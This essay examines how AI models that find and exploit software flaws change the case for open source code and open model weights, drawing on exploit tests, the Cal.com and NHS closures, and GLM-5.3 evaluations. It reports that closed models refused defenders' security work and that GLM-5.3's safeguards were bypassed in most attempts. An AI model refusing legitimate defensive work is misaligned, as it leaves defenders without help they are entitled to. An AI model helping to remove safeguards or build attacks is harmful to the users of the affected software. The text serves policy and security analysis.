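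Real attacks would be harder. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, and the full browser has further defences. The Windows exploits need an attacker who already has an account on the machine. The model was also told that each change was a security fix and, for Firefox, how serious the flaw was. An attacker watching Firefox's public code would first have to pick out the security fixes from all the other changes.

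Anthropic's public models did much worse than Mythos Preview. With their safeguards off, the best of them produced two Firefox exploits and none for Windows. That gap did not last long. Lbath and colleagues cite a later test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3, released in August, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using information that was public when each release came out.

The experiment measured what attackers could do with a fix, but they do not yet seem to be doing it on a large scale. The usual delay between a CVE record and a known attack had not shortened by mid-2026. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic's findings and knows of attacks on only two of those vulnerabilities.

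### When open and closed fixes become visible

Hiding the source did not stop the model from turning Microsoft's fixes into exploits. It succeeded with 38% of the Windows fixes and 44% of the Firefox ones. The flaws were too different for that small gap to mean much, and Windows and Firefox differ more in timing.

Firefox's developers add most fixes to the public code before releasing the version that contains them. For the fixes in the experiment, the median gap was 19 days. During that time, attackers can read a fix that users cannot yet install. With Microsoft's monthly releases, outsiders normally have no new binary to examine until the day users can install it.

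Suppose an attacker needs one day to turn a visible fix into an exploit. This is how long users would be exposed:

| When the user updates | Firefox, fix public for 19 days before release | Windows, fix public on release day |
|---|---|---|
| On release day | 18 days | None |
| A week later | 25 days | 6 days |

An extra 19 days rarely mattered when exploits took two months to write, but those days can now make up most of the time that a user who installs fixes promptly is at risk.

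An open project can avoid much of this delay without closing its code. It can prepare a fix in private and publish it on the day of the release, as the OpenSSL team did with Heartbleed. Fewer people can then check the fix beforehand, and everyone who works on it has to keep it secret. Torvalds has chosen to handle AI-found flaws in public, because he expects other people to find them too. That makes sense if attackers probably know of the flaw already, but otherwise working on the fix in public reveals it to them.

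More frequent releases also help. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, has adopted a two-week cycle because AI is finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Ubuntu users rely on Canonical to release the kernel developers' fixes, so a fix can be public for some time before it reaches them.

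Users then have to install the update, a problem that open and closed software share. In one of the faster systems for managing company computers, a Windows update takes about seven days to reach 90% of machines, which don't have to restart until day 11. Many organizations are far slower. Lbath and colleagues cite one study in which a patch could take more than six months to reach 90% of company machines. They also cite a Verizon report that in 2025 organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Medical devices and factory equipment may wait even longer or never get the update.

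### Fixes that never reach users

Some public fixes don't reach users. Open-source developers usually make changes in a main copy of the code and keep separate copies for the versions people run. Someone has to copy each security fix from the main copy into every version the project still supports, which is called backporting. If they forget, attackers can read the fix, but users of that version have no update to install.

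Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searches for such gaps automatically. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says he has found thousands by his own count, some of them serious and in well-known projects, but he gives no breakdown. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the public note on the change often included a security advisory number, which made the most serious cases easy to find. Nisimi blames a lack of time more than carelessness. Backporting is mostly manual work, and small projects tend to put their effort into new features.

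A closed-source company can also forget to backport a fix, but outsiders can't see a fix that never ships in any version. An open project publishes its unfinished work too, so a forgotten backport is more dangerous there. AI could help, since Linux kernel maintainers accepted every backport that one AI agent submitted.

Other fixes ship without any announcement. *Silent but Deadly* (Barber, 2026) cites research that up to half of the security fixes in open-source projects have no CVE record or advisory. Developers sometimes leave a fix unannounced on purpose, hoping that attackers won't notice it. That was more likely to work when someone had to read thousands of changes to find the important one. An AI model can read them all, while users who see no warning have little reason to update quickly. Rescorla thought that closed-source companies benefited from being able to hide a fix inside a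 larger update, but they have also lost some of that advantage now that AI can compare the old and new binaries.

Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of fixes later turn out to be incomplete or can be bypassed. Such a fix may leave users worse off than before, because it points attackers to a weak part of the code that they can still exploit.

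### When repair takes years

Two cases from cryptography show how much the value of publicity depends on how quickly flaws can be fixed. HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Its designers had published it so that other experts could look for weaknesses, and it had survived two years of review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

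Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing the attack put no users at risk, and it kept a weak design out of use. This is the best case for openness, and it is also how Kerckhoffs's principle is supposed to work, with experts attacking a public design before anyone relies on it.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses that they could not handle in this way. They said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They said that they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, meant to resist quantum computers, were not affected. Both companies plan to finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

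Replacing an algorithm takes much longer than installing a patch. Two computers can use a new algorithm only if both support it, so browsers, servers, bank cards and many other devices have to change, and some are difficult to update. If the companies had published their methods, attackers could have started work that day, while most defenders would have needed months or years to switch. The companies announced only that the weaknesses exist, which gave users a reason to hurry without giving attackers the details.

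Secrecy also has drawbacks here. Most outside cryptographers can't check the findings, and users don't know which of their systems are at risk. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid, but most people have to trust that confirmation. The secret may also not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third with a similar model could do the same. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed any slowdown in research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

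If any of the weaknesses affect encryption, someone who recorded messages before the move to new algorithms may still be able to read them, however quickly the move happens.

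## Should a project close its code because of AI?

On 14 April 2026, Cal.com, which runs an online service for booking appointments, stopped publishing the code of its main product after five years as an open-source company. Its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*. He argued that breaking into a program used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but AI can now scan an open codebase systematically. He compared publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He hopes Cal.com can reopen the code one day.

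Cal.com moved its scheduling software from the AGPL, an open-source licence, to a proprietary one. It also released a reduced version, Cal.diy, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the code for almost any purpose. Keith Williams of Cal.com wrote that Cal.diy keeps the full scheduling engine, the booking infrastructure and the framework for add-on apps. According to its project page, Cal.diy omits automated workflows, single sign-on and features for teams and organizations, among other things. Customers who run the commercial edition on their own servers can still read its source in a private repository.

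### Security or business?

Many readers did not believe that Cal.com closed its code for security. Several comments under Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* called the reason an excuse for a company that no longer needed its community. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, did not accuse Cal.com of bad faith but thought security was a convenient way to present a business decision. Competitors can copy open code and sell a hosted version for less, communities argue with the owner's choices, and investors ask why the company is giving its product away. Pumfleet denied a business motive, telling ZDNet that the decision was "entirely around the vulnerability that open source introduces".

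The missing features are mostly ones that businesses pay for, which fits a commercial motive. But the service that stores customers' bookings also runs those features, so leaving them out fits a security motive too. The choice of licence is slight evidence against a commercial motive, because the MIT licence gives competitors more freedom than the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version online to share their changes. Outsiders can't determine the founders' motive, and knowing it wouldn't show whether closing the code makes customers safer.

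### NHS England closes, Discourse stays open

Two weeks later, NHS England, which leads the English health service, also started to close code. HSJ, a health-service trade publication, reports that NHS England told teams in guidance issued on 29 April to make all open repositories private by default by 11 May. Researchers with access to Claude Mythos Preview had warned NHS England that the model could find severe vulnerabilities in open-source software used across the health service. A spokesperson told Digital Health News that the restriction was temporary and that NHS England would still publish code "where there is a clear need" (*NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026). *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), a brief that opposes the closures, reports that counts of the repositories closed by 17 May range from nearly 200 to more than 850.

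One of the researchers who found the flaws told HSJ that the restriction would not improve security. If the flaws are in common software that other people maintain, closing NHS England's own repositories does not hide them. It may hide which of that software NHS England uses, but that is a small obstacle to an attacker who can probe the systems directly.

On 14 May, the UK's Government Digital Service and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published guidance that contradicts NHS England's approach. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* accepts that public source code helps attackers somewhat and that AI may increase the effect. But it tells departments to keep code open by default, because it matters more whether flaws exist and how fast the owner fixes them. A team that wants to close some code has to explain who the attacker is, what publication would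 add, and how harm would realistically follow. It also has to review the exception periodically.

Kimmich and John add that downloadable models now trail the best closed ones by only four or five months, so a decision based on one restricted model will soon be out of date. This is a weak argument for openness, because hiding code becomes more useful as more attackers get powerful models, unless those attackers can study the code another way.

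Discourse responded to Cal.com by keeping its own code open. More than 22,000 communities use its software, and it says it has seen no evidence in 13 years of public development that openness made the software less secure. James Perkins of Unkey, whose software handles other companies' access keys, also decided to keep the code public, but thought Cal.com's approach could work for the right product.

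### Old copies

Closing a repository does not remove the copies that people have already made. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the NHS's digital unit, wrote in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) that he had helped back up every NHS repository and that the licences allow people to republish them.

Old copies of the code slowly become less useful to attackers as the owner changes it. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws on the day it closes. Each year the owner removes a fifth of the flaws and programmers add 20 new ones, so the total stays at 100. An attacker with the old copy can read the code behind all 100 flaws on the first day, 80 after a year and about 51 after three years, when the other 49 are in code the attacker has never seen. Closing the code therefore hides very few flaws at first and about half after three years, but honest outsiders lose access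 to new code immediately.

An owner can speed this up by rewriting the most sensitive parts. Pumfleet says that Cal.com's production code differs a lot from Cal.diy, with major rewrites of how it identifies users and handles data. When Cal.com fixes a flaw in code the two still share, it can either publish the same fix in Cal.diy, which shows attackers where the flaw was, or keep the fix private, which leaves Cal.diy's users exposed. Publishing the fix is safe for customers of the hosted service if Cal.com updates its own servers first.

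Closing can also be hard to reverse. The government guidance warns that private code gets less reuse and outside scrutiny and that teams diverge over time, so publishing the code safely again takes more work. Cal.com and NHS England said their decisions might be temporary, but neither announced a date or condition for reopening.

### Scanning without outsiders

The owner of closed code can scan it with the same AI models that attackers use. Many critics asked why Cal.com didn't do that. Pumfleet answered, in part, that each AI security product finds different vulnerabilities, so the company had no reliable way to tell whether its code was safe. He also lacked access to the best model. In a May panel discussion transcribed in apenwarr (2026), *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, he said that something might exist that could completely break his code and that he had no good opportunity to defend against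 it.

The complaint that tools disagree is accurate, since only one of 121 possible flaws in Echo's study turned up in all three models' searches. But this is a reason to stay open as well as a reason to close, because an owner who can't rely on a single scan has more need of outsiders with other tools and more reason to fear attackers with them. Whether to stay open depends on whether openness would attract enough extra honest testing, which is the term (λ − 1)T_D in the extended Anderson model. Cal.com also quoted Huzaifa Ahmad, the head of Hex Security, who said open applications are 5 to 10 times easier to exploit than closed ones. That is well above the estimate of about 2 for ordinary shipped software. It could be right for a hosted service, where attackers have no binary to study, but no published study has measured it.

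Lack of access has since become a weaker reason. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic lets customers on its Enterprise plans scan their own code with a later Mythos model. Even in May, the other panel speaker, the chief executive of the network company Tailscale, was more hopeful than Pumfleet. He argued that most code has never had a security review, so constant AI review should make software much harder to attack, provided defenders get each new model first.

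Owners can find many flaws by scanning their own code. Discourse fixed 50 security issues in one monthly release after finding them by running GPT-5.4 for several days. The model examined hundreds of parts of the program one at a time. An agent then had to prove each suspected flaw with a failing test on a working copy before a person looked at it. Discourse estimated that a full scan costs $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 on a subscription. A year earlier, it had paid outside firms tens of thousands of dollars for worse results.

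A closed company could have run the same scans, which weakens Discourse's argument that these fixes support openness. Its better evidence is that hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches over the years. But Discourse has stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, because AI now lets so many people find them that the company struggles to judge claims fairly. Outsiders can still report flaws, but they have less reason to look for them.

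### Outspending the attacker

On the day of Cal.com's announcement, the writer Drew Breunig published *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), whose argument people soon used against closing code. Breunig drew on a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models tried to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost about $12,500 with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts, and the models were still making progress when their budgets ran out. Breunig concluded that security now depends on spending more than attackers do on using AI to find flaws. He compared this to cryptocurrencies, in which computers compete by doing the most calculation.

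The models have improved since. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished the test, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had finished it once in ten attempts. But the test measures how well a model breaks into a simulated network that has a known way through, so it doesn't show that more spending will keep uncovering unknown flaws in code that others have already searched.

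The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, objected that finding bugs is not like mining cryptocurrency. Enough computation will always solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a model that searches the same code repeatedly eventually runs out of new lines of reasoning. His example is an old flaw in OpenBSD that does harm only when several small mistakes combine. The weaker models he tried sometimes identified one of the mistakes, but never how the mistakes combined. He expects the side with better models and earlier access to them to win.

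Both are probably right within limits. In the Windows tests, GPT-6 Sol was finding bugs faster as its budget ran out, so a model can take a long time to find every bug it can. After that, only a better model helps. In Anderson's model, outspending the attacker isn't enough either, because an attacker who searches far less than the defenders can still expect to find some flaws.

### A scan for a thousand users

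If security depends on spending, sharing the cost should help. Breunig extended Linus's law ("given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow") from eyeballs to tokens. Breunig argued that companies relying on an open library can together make it safer than any one of them could make its own replacement. Willison (2026) drew the same conclusion, which counts against the growing practice of having AI write private substitutes for shared libraries.

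Suppose a thorough scan of a library and the repairs cost $100,000 and would save each of its 1,000 users an average of $500 by preventing break-ins. No user would pay for this alone. If everyone pays $100, each gains $400 on average. But everyone gets the safer library whether or not they pay.

| Users who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
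| 1,000 | $100 | $400 | – |
| 500 | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| 200 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 100 | $1,000 | −$500 | $500 |
| 1 | $100,000 | −$99,500 | $500 |

Each user does best by letting the others pay, which economists call free-riding. Once fewer than 200 are willing to pay, those who remain would lose money, so they stop too and nobody gets the scan. One solution is to collect pledges and charge people only if enough of them sign up. A single large user could also solve the problem, since a company that expected to save $150,000 would buy the whole scan for its own benefit and the other 999 users would get it free.

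Schneier on Security points out that attackers can also spread their costs, because they can use one flaw against many targets. Breunig accepts that they will spend more on attacking a popular library for this reason. If a flaw is worth $50 per victim, an attacker can justify spending up to $50,000 on a library with 1,000 users but only $50 on one user's private substitute. A popular library is therefore safer only if its users actually pool their money to protect it.

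Customers can pool money for a scan even when the code is closed. A closed-source company with 1,000 customers can add $100 to each bill and buy the same scan, and nobody can free-ride because customers who don't pay don't get the product. The pooling argument therefore favours shared software, open or closed, over one-off software. Open code also lets any user search it without asking permission, so the one large company in the example could scan it on its own.

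AI is also making the search for flaws a small part of the total cost, because repairs aren't getting cheaper as quickly. At Discourse's figure of $2,000 a scan, many users could afford one on their own. But if a scan produces 200 valid reports and each takes a maintainer five hours, the repairs take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. A user who buys the scan and sends the results to an unpaid volunteer leaves the volunteer to do that work for free.

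### Free scans from Anthropic

Some companies now look for security flaws in open-source code for free. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) regularly scans open-source projects with the company's strongest models and sends the findings straight to the maintainers, with no person checking them first. Projects choose to join and can leave. Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that they can also tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to judge severity. Unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline, which takes some pressure off maintainers.

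Anthropic had professional testers check 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version, covering 48 projects. The testers judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or duplicates, and one was wrong. An engineer at OpenSSL told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, particularly when they came with a working exploit.

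The results for curl, which its maintainer describes in Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*, were less useful. On 5 November the scanner sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, rating 44 of them low and one medium. Curl's maintainers, who had recently raised their standard for calling a bug a vulnerability, accepted five, all low. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but it usually exaggerated how much the problem mattered.

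The results differ partly because the testers examined only high- or critical-severity findings, while people had already searched curl so thoroughly that few serious flaws were left. For such a project, a free scan mostly creates work for the maintainers. Stenberg found the reports far too long and usually had to write the fix himself. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open, and he was thinking about leaving the program if the findings stayed this trivial. He added that if curl had not asked for the scan, someone else would probably have found the same flaws and reported them one by one.

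OSS Scanner removes the free-riding problem for finding flaws but not for fixing them. Anthropic accepts mainly established, widely used projects and says the service is for those that already keep up with serious reports. That is sensible, since more reports would not help a project that can't fix the ones it has, but it leaves out libraries that nobody maintains. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects, an average of fewer than eight each, and most of the flaws were still unfixed. Anthropic has since promised $35 million in credits to groups that patch open-source projects or automate the work, but the credits pay for AI, not for maintainers' time.

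### Other uses of source code

Users can check source code for backdoors as well as accidental flaws. A backdoor is a hidden way into the software that a programmer has added on purpose. An owner who plants one will not report it after an internal scan, so someone else has to be able to read the code.

Source code makes this check easier but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. In 2024, an attacker who had spent about two years earning the trust of the main maintainer of XZ Utils, an open-source compression library, put a backdoor in it. Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release, so someone who read just the public repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should. The check is weaker still for a hosted service, because users can't tell whether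 its servers are running the published code.

Users with the source can also fix a flaw without waiting for the owner, and can maintain a program after the owner abandons it. If the owner of a closed program goes out of business, users may never get another security update. AI makes it more feasible for a small company to repair or adopt old code, though someone still has to judge whether the repair works. According to the government guidance, open code also lets departments reuse each other's work and avoid depending on one supplier. Perkins adds that customers can see how quickly an open project fixes its flaws, which they can't do with a closed one.

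An owner can offer some of this without publishing the code. Cal.com, for example, gives certain customers access to its private repository, so they can check for backdoors and write fixes. But few customers are likely to review the code for the owner's benefit, judging by how rarely the Gauntlet firewall's customers did.

### Three kinds of project

A well-funded open project such as Firefox would gain little from closing its code. Attackers could still download the browser and analyse the binary, and Mythos Preview built exploits from Microsoft's closed fixes almost as often as from Firefox's open ones. Mozilla would lose outside readers, and users could no longer check the code. Closing the code would mainly help Mozilla hide fixes until their release, which it can already do by preparing them in private.

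Neither closing a neglected library nor leaving it open solves the problem. Other programs already contain its code, so closing it would hide almost nothing and would make it harder for a volunteer or a company to take over. Leaving it open does not make it safe, because free-riding users may never pay for repairs. The government guidance rightly advises finding someone to take responsibility for such code or no longer using it. A company that depends on the library will often get more security by paying a developer to fix it than by paying for another scan.

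A hosted service has the best case for keeping its code private, because attackers have no copy of the program to take apart and one update protects every customer. A new service that scans its code with several models and fixes what they find could reasonably stay closed. Cal.com gains less from closing than a new service would, because attackers can still learn how large parts of it work from old copies and Cal.diy. Its customers will be safer only if the company searches its code well enough to make up for the honest outsiders who can no longer read it.

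## Does the argument carry over to releasing model weights?

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input. Some developers publish them, as the Chinese company Z.ai does with its GLM models, so anyone can run and alter the model on their own computers. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their best models private and let people use those models only through the company's servers. Many people call open-weight models "open source" and defend them with arguments first made for programs like Linux, but only some of those arguments apply to weights.

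### What people download

Weights are more like a binary than like source code. The closest equivalent to a model's source code is its training data and training code, which many developers of open-weight models keep private. Most open-weight models don't meet the Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI, which requires the weights, the training code and detailed information about the data.

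A programmer can point to the place in OpenSSL where the length check was missing, but nobody can locate a flaw in a model that way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports the release of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights, and no single weight is right or wrong by itself. Outsiders can test how the model behaves, and researchers are developing tools to study what happens inside it, but nobody can read it line by line. Weights are still much easier to alter than a binary, because users can train a downloaded model further to suit their language or their company's code.

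| | Source code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| **How can outsiders check it?** | By reading and testing it | Mainly by testing it |
| **What is a fix?** | Usually a few changed lines | Usually a new version of the model |
| **Can the owner recall it?** | No, but old copies become a poorer guide to the current program | No, and old copies keep all their abilities |
| **Who suffers from an attack?** | Mostly the program's users | Often people who never used the model |

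The last row matters most. Publishing OpenSSL's code helped people find flaws in OpenSSL, but publishing a model that is good at reading code helps them find flaws in OpenSSL, Windows and other software, even if the model itself has none. Someone can use GLM-5.3 to prepare an attack on a hospital whose staff have never heard of it.

Linus's law therefore applies to only part of the problem. Outsiders can report flaws in a model, such as giving wrong answers or obeying instructions hidden in a web page, and the developer can correct them in the next version. But if a model helps a criminal break into a shop, the developer has no bug to fix. Extra testers can measure a dangerous ability, but they can't remove it from copies that people have already downloaded.

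An old copy of a model can still become less useful to attackers, because other people can fix the flaws it can find. In DEEPBINARY, the test of AI agents on parts of the Windows kernel, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found ten bugs in the first third of its budget, seven in the second and two in the last. If Microsoft ran the same model and fixed everything it found, an attacker with that model would have a harder time finding flaws to exploit. The protection would be incomplete, since repeated runs of one model can find different flaws, and users would be protected only once they installed the fixes.

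### The debate before 2025

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), written before any of these systems existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to do good in the short and medium term by spreading useful technology and speeding up research. He worried most about the period when someone comes close to building a machine more capable than people. A developer with a long lead can slow down and work on safety, but if everything is public, rivals are close behind and a developer that pauses may be overtaken. He also saw a counterargument, that openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself.

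Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a limited example of a developer using its lead this way. How much that helped defenders depends partly on how long the lead lasted.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) challenged the use of computer security's disclosure rules for AI research. They accepted that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, since the program's maker can usually fix it and send the fix to users. But they thought nobody could assume the same for AI research. If a publication helps people write convincing lies or identify strangers by their faces, there may be no fix, because the weakness is in how people and institutions work. Shevlane and Dafoe also asked whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they had the skill to use it.

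Their argument applies less fully to a model that finds software flaws than to most other dangerous AI, because developers can fix the software. But writing and installing fixes is slow, and AI has greatly reduced the skill that attackers need. The argument fits a model that helps someone make a biological weapon much better, because nobody can protect everyone from a disease by sending out a patch.

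In 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI applied similar reasoning to weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recognised that open models had done a lot of good, but argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish. It recommended seeking many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers special access or releasing a model in stages. The danger was then a forecast, because the open models of the time were poor at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

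Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued for better evidence of marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. Measuring it requires naming a specific threat, describing the existing risk and defences, showing what the open model adds, and assessing how easily defenders could respond. Most of the studies they reviewed skipped some of these steps. For automated vulnerability finding, they knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully, and they noted that defenders could use the same tools.

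That was a fair summary of the evidence in early 2024, but it is now out of date. Open-weight models can find real flaws without human help and turn published fixes into working attacks. The method is still useful, but it has a weakness when releases follow each other quickly, because each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last one, which is already public. If every release makes attackers 10% more capable, no single release seems important, but seven of them almost double what attackers can do.

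### Four to eight months behind

Several organizations have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on security tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or analysing a binary, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

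Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 comparable on security to a closed model from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on the research group Epoch AI's index. Lbath and colleagues compared scores on twelve security benchmarks since 2024 and found a typical delay of about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10. Because that figure includes earlier years, it may miss some of the recent narrowing.

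These delays compare what models can do, which isn't always what the public can get from them. When CAISI tested another open model, Kimi K3, it switched off the safeguards of the American closed models so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities. The public versions have those safeguards on. So for an attacker without special access, the best open model may be closer to the best available tool than the delay suggests, or may even be that tool.

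### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's reported score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, was higher than those of two leading American models. That score shows little about the newest abilities, because models now do so well on CyberGym that Anthropic no longer reports its results.

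Anthropic's comparison is more informative. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. On a benchmark of flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. The difference of about six successes could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for security work, about four months behind the American frontier.

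The security firm Irregular tested the model more broadly, on 13 simulated attacks that each required several stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

GLM-5.3 was much weaker at finding unknown flaws in Windows. In DEEPBINARY's main comparison, Kim and colleagues gave every model the same number of output tokens:

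| Model | Weights | Bugs found | Token cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 13 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 4 | $23 |

The two results for GLM-5.3 are compatible because building an exploit and finding a flaw are different tasks. The model started with a known flaw in Anthropic's test, but in DEEPBINARY it had to find flaws among thousands of functions. It opened 113 of the 154 functions that contained a flaw but reported flaws in only 13 of them. An attacker with GLM-5.3 is therefore a greater danger to people who haven't installed a published fix than to people whose software has only undiscovered flaws.

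The open models look more dangerous when judged by cost than by the number of bugs they found. Searching all 12 components with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $208. The judge rated nine of its 19 bugs as the most serious kinds, compared with five of Grok's 25. A criminal doesn't need 116 flaws in Windows, and few would find $208 too expensive. Spending more might not have turned up many more bugs, judging by how few DeepSeek found toward the end.

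### Attackers on their own machines

A closed model is a hosted service, like Cal.com's booking service, so its owner can see how people use it. Google knew that hackers were asking Gemini to help find flaws in router software because it could see their requests. A provider can also refuse a request, close an account or withdraw a model. If the same hackers ran GLM-5.3 on their own computers, Z.ai would have no record of it and no way to stop them. AISI describes the risk of misuse from releasing a model's weights as "persistent and irreversible".

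Z.ai tried to limit misuse. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them. The effects of the training come with the weights, but people who have the weights can remove an open model's safeguards. GLM-5.3's safeguards were already weak. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, attackers got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

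It is harder to show that attackers have used the model to do serious damage. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. That is a reasonable point against predictions of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show that the release was harmless. Investigators often can't tell which model an intruder used, and with an open model no provider has records to check.

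By the end of the month, Lambert was less sure. He returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, including flaws in PHP and GitLab, that some people called "Black October". His best guess was that more people and money were going into repairs, and he saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures don't settle the argument, because defenders searching with AI would also produce a wave of them, whether or not open models had helped attackers.

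### Defenders without an invitation

Access programs leave out many people who want to fix software. Project Glasswing, for example, left out independent researchers and Chinese companies. Mosk argues that restricted release therefore makes software less secure in some countries than in others. This also affects people outside those countries, since people in many countries use Chinese routers and cameras, and attackers can use an insecure router to reach its owner's network.

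Closed models may refuse to help even companies that have access to them. Defenders have to analyse attack code and build test exploits, and a cautious model may not distinguish them from attackers. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 for security work when American models refused. An open model can also run inside a company's own network, so the company doesn't have to send private code to an AI provider. The provider can't withdraw the model halfway through a project either.

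Low prices help defenders too, especially volunteers. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far. Open models are also good at fixing vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in which DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81% to 84% for two leading OpenAI models. Help with fixes may matter more than a better tool for finding vulnerabilities to a maintainer who already has more reports than they can handle.

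These benefits have to be weighed against the fact that the same release equips attackers. Anderson's model shows what the answer depends on. In the earlier example, defenders have done 10,000 units of testing on a program, continue at 200 units a month, and face attackers who search 100 units a month. With a K of 50, attackers can expect to find about 0.4 flaws a month a year from now. An AI model then appears that makes its users ten times as productive:

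| Who has the model | Defenders' total testing after a year | Flaws attackers find per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12,400 | 0.4 |
| Both sides | 34,000 | 1.5 |
| Attackers only | 12,400 | 4.0 |

Publishing the weights makes this program less safe if attackers would otherwise have no such model, but much safer if they already have one and the program's owner uses the weights. The dispute is therefore largely about what attackers would have without the release. They might steal a closed model's weights, get past its safeguards, or wait for another developer to publish something similar. Waiting is easy because open models are only four to eight months behind. But this reasoning can justify almost any release if every developer points to the others, and attackers would have to wait longer if several developers held back at once.

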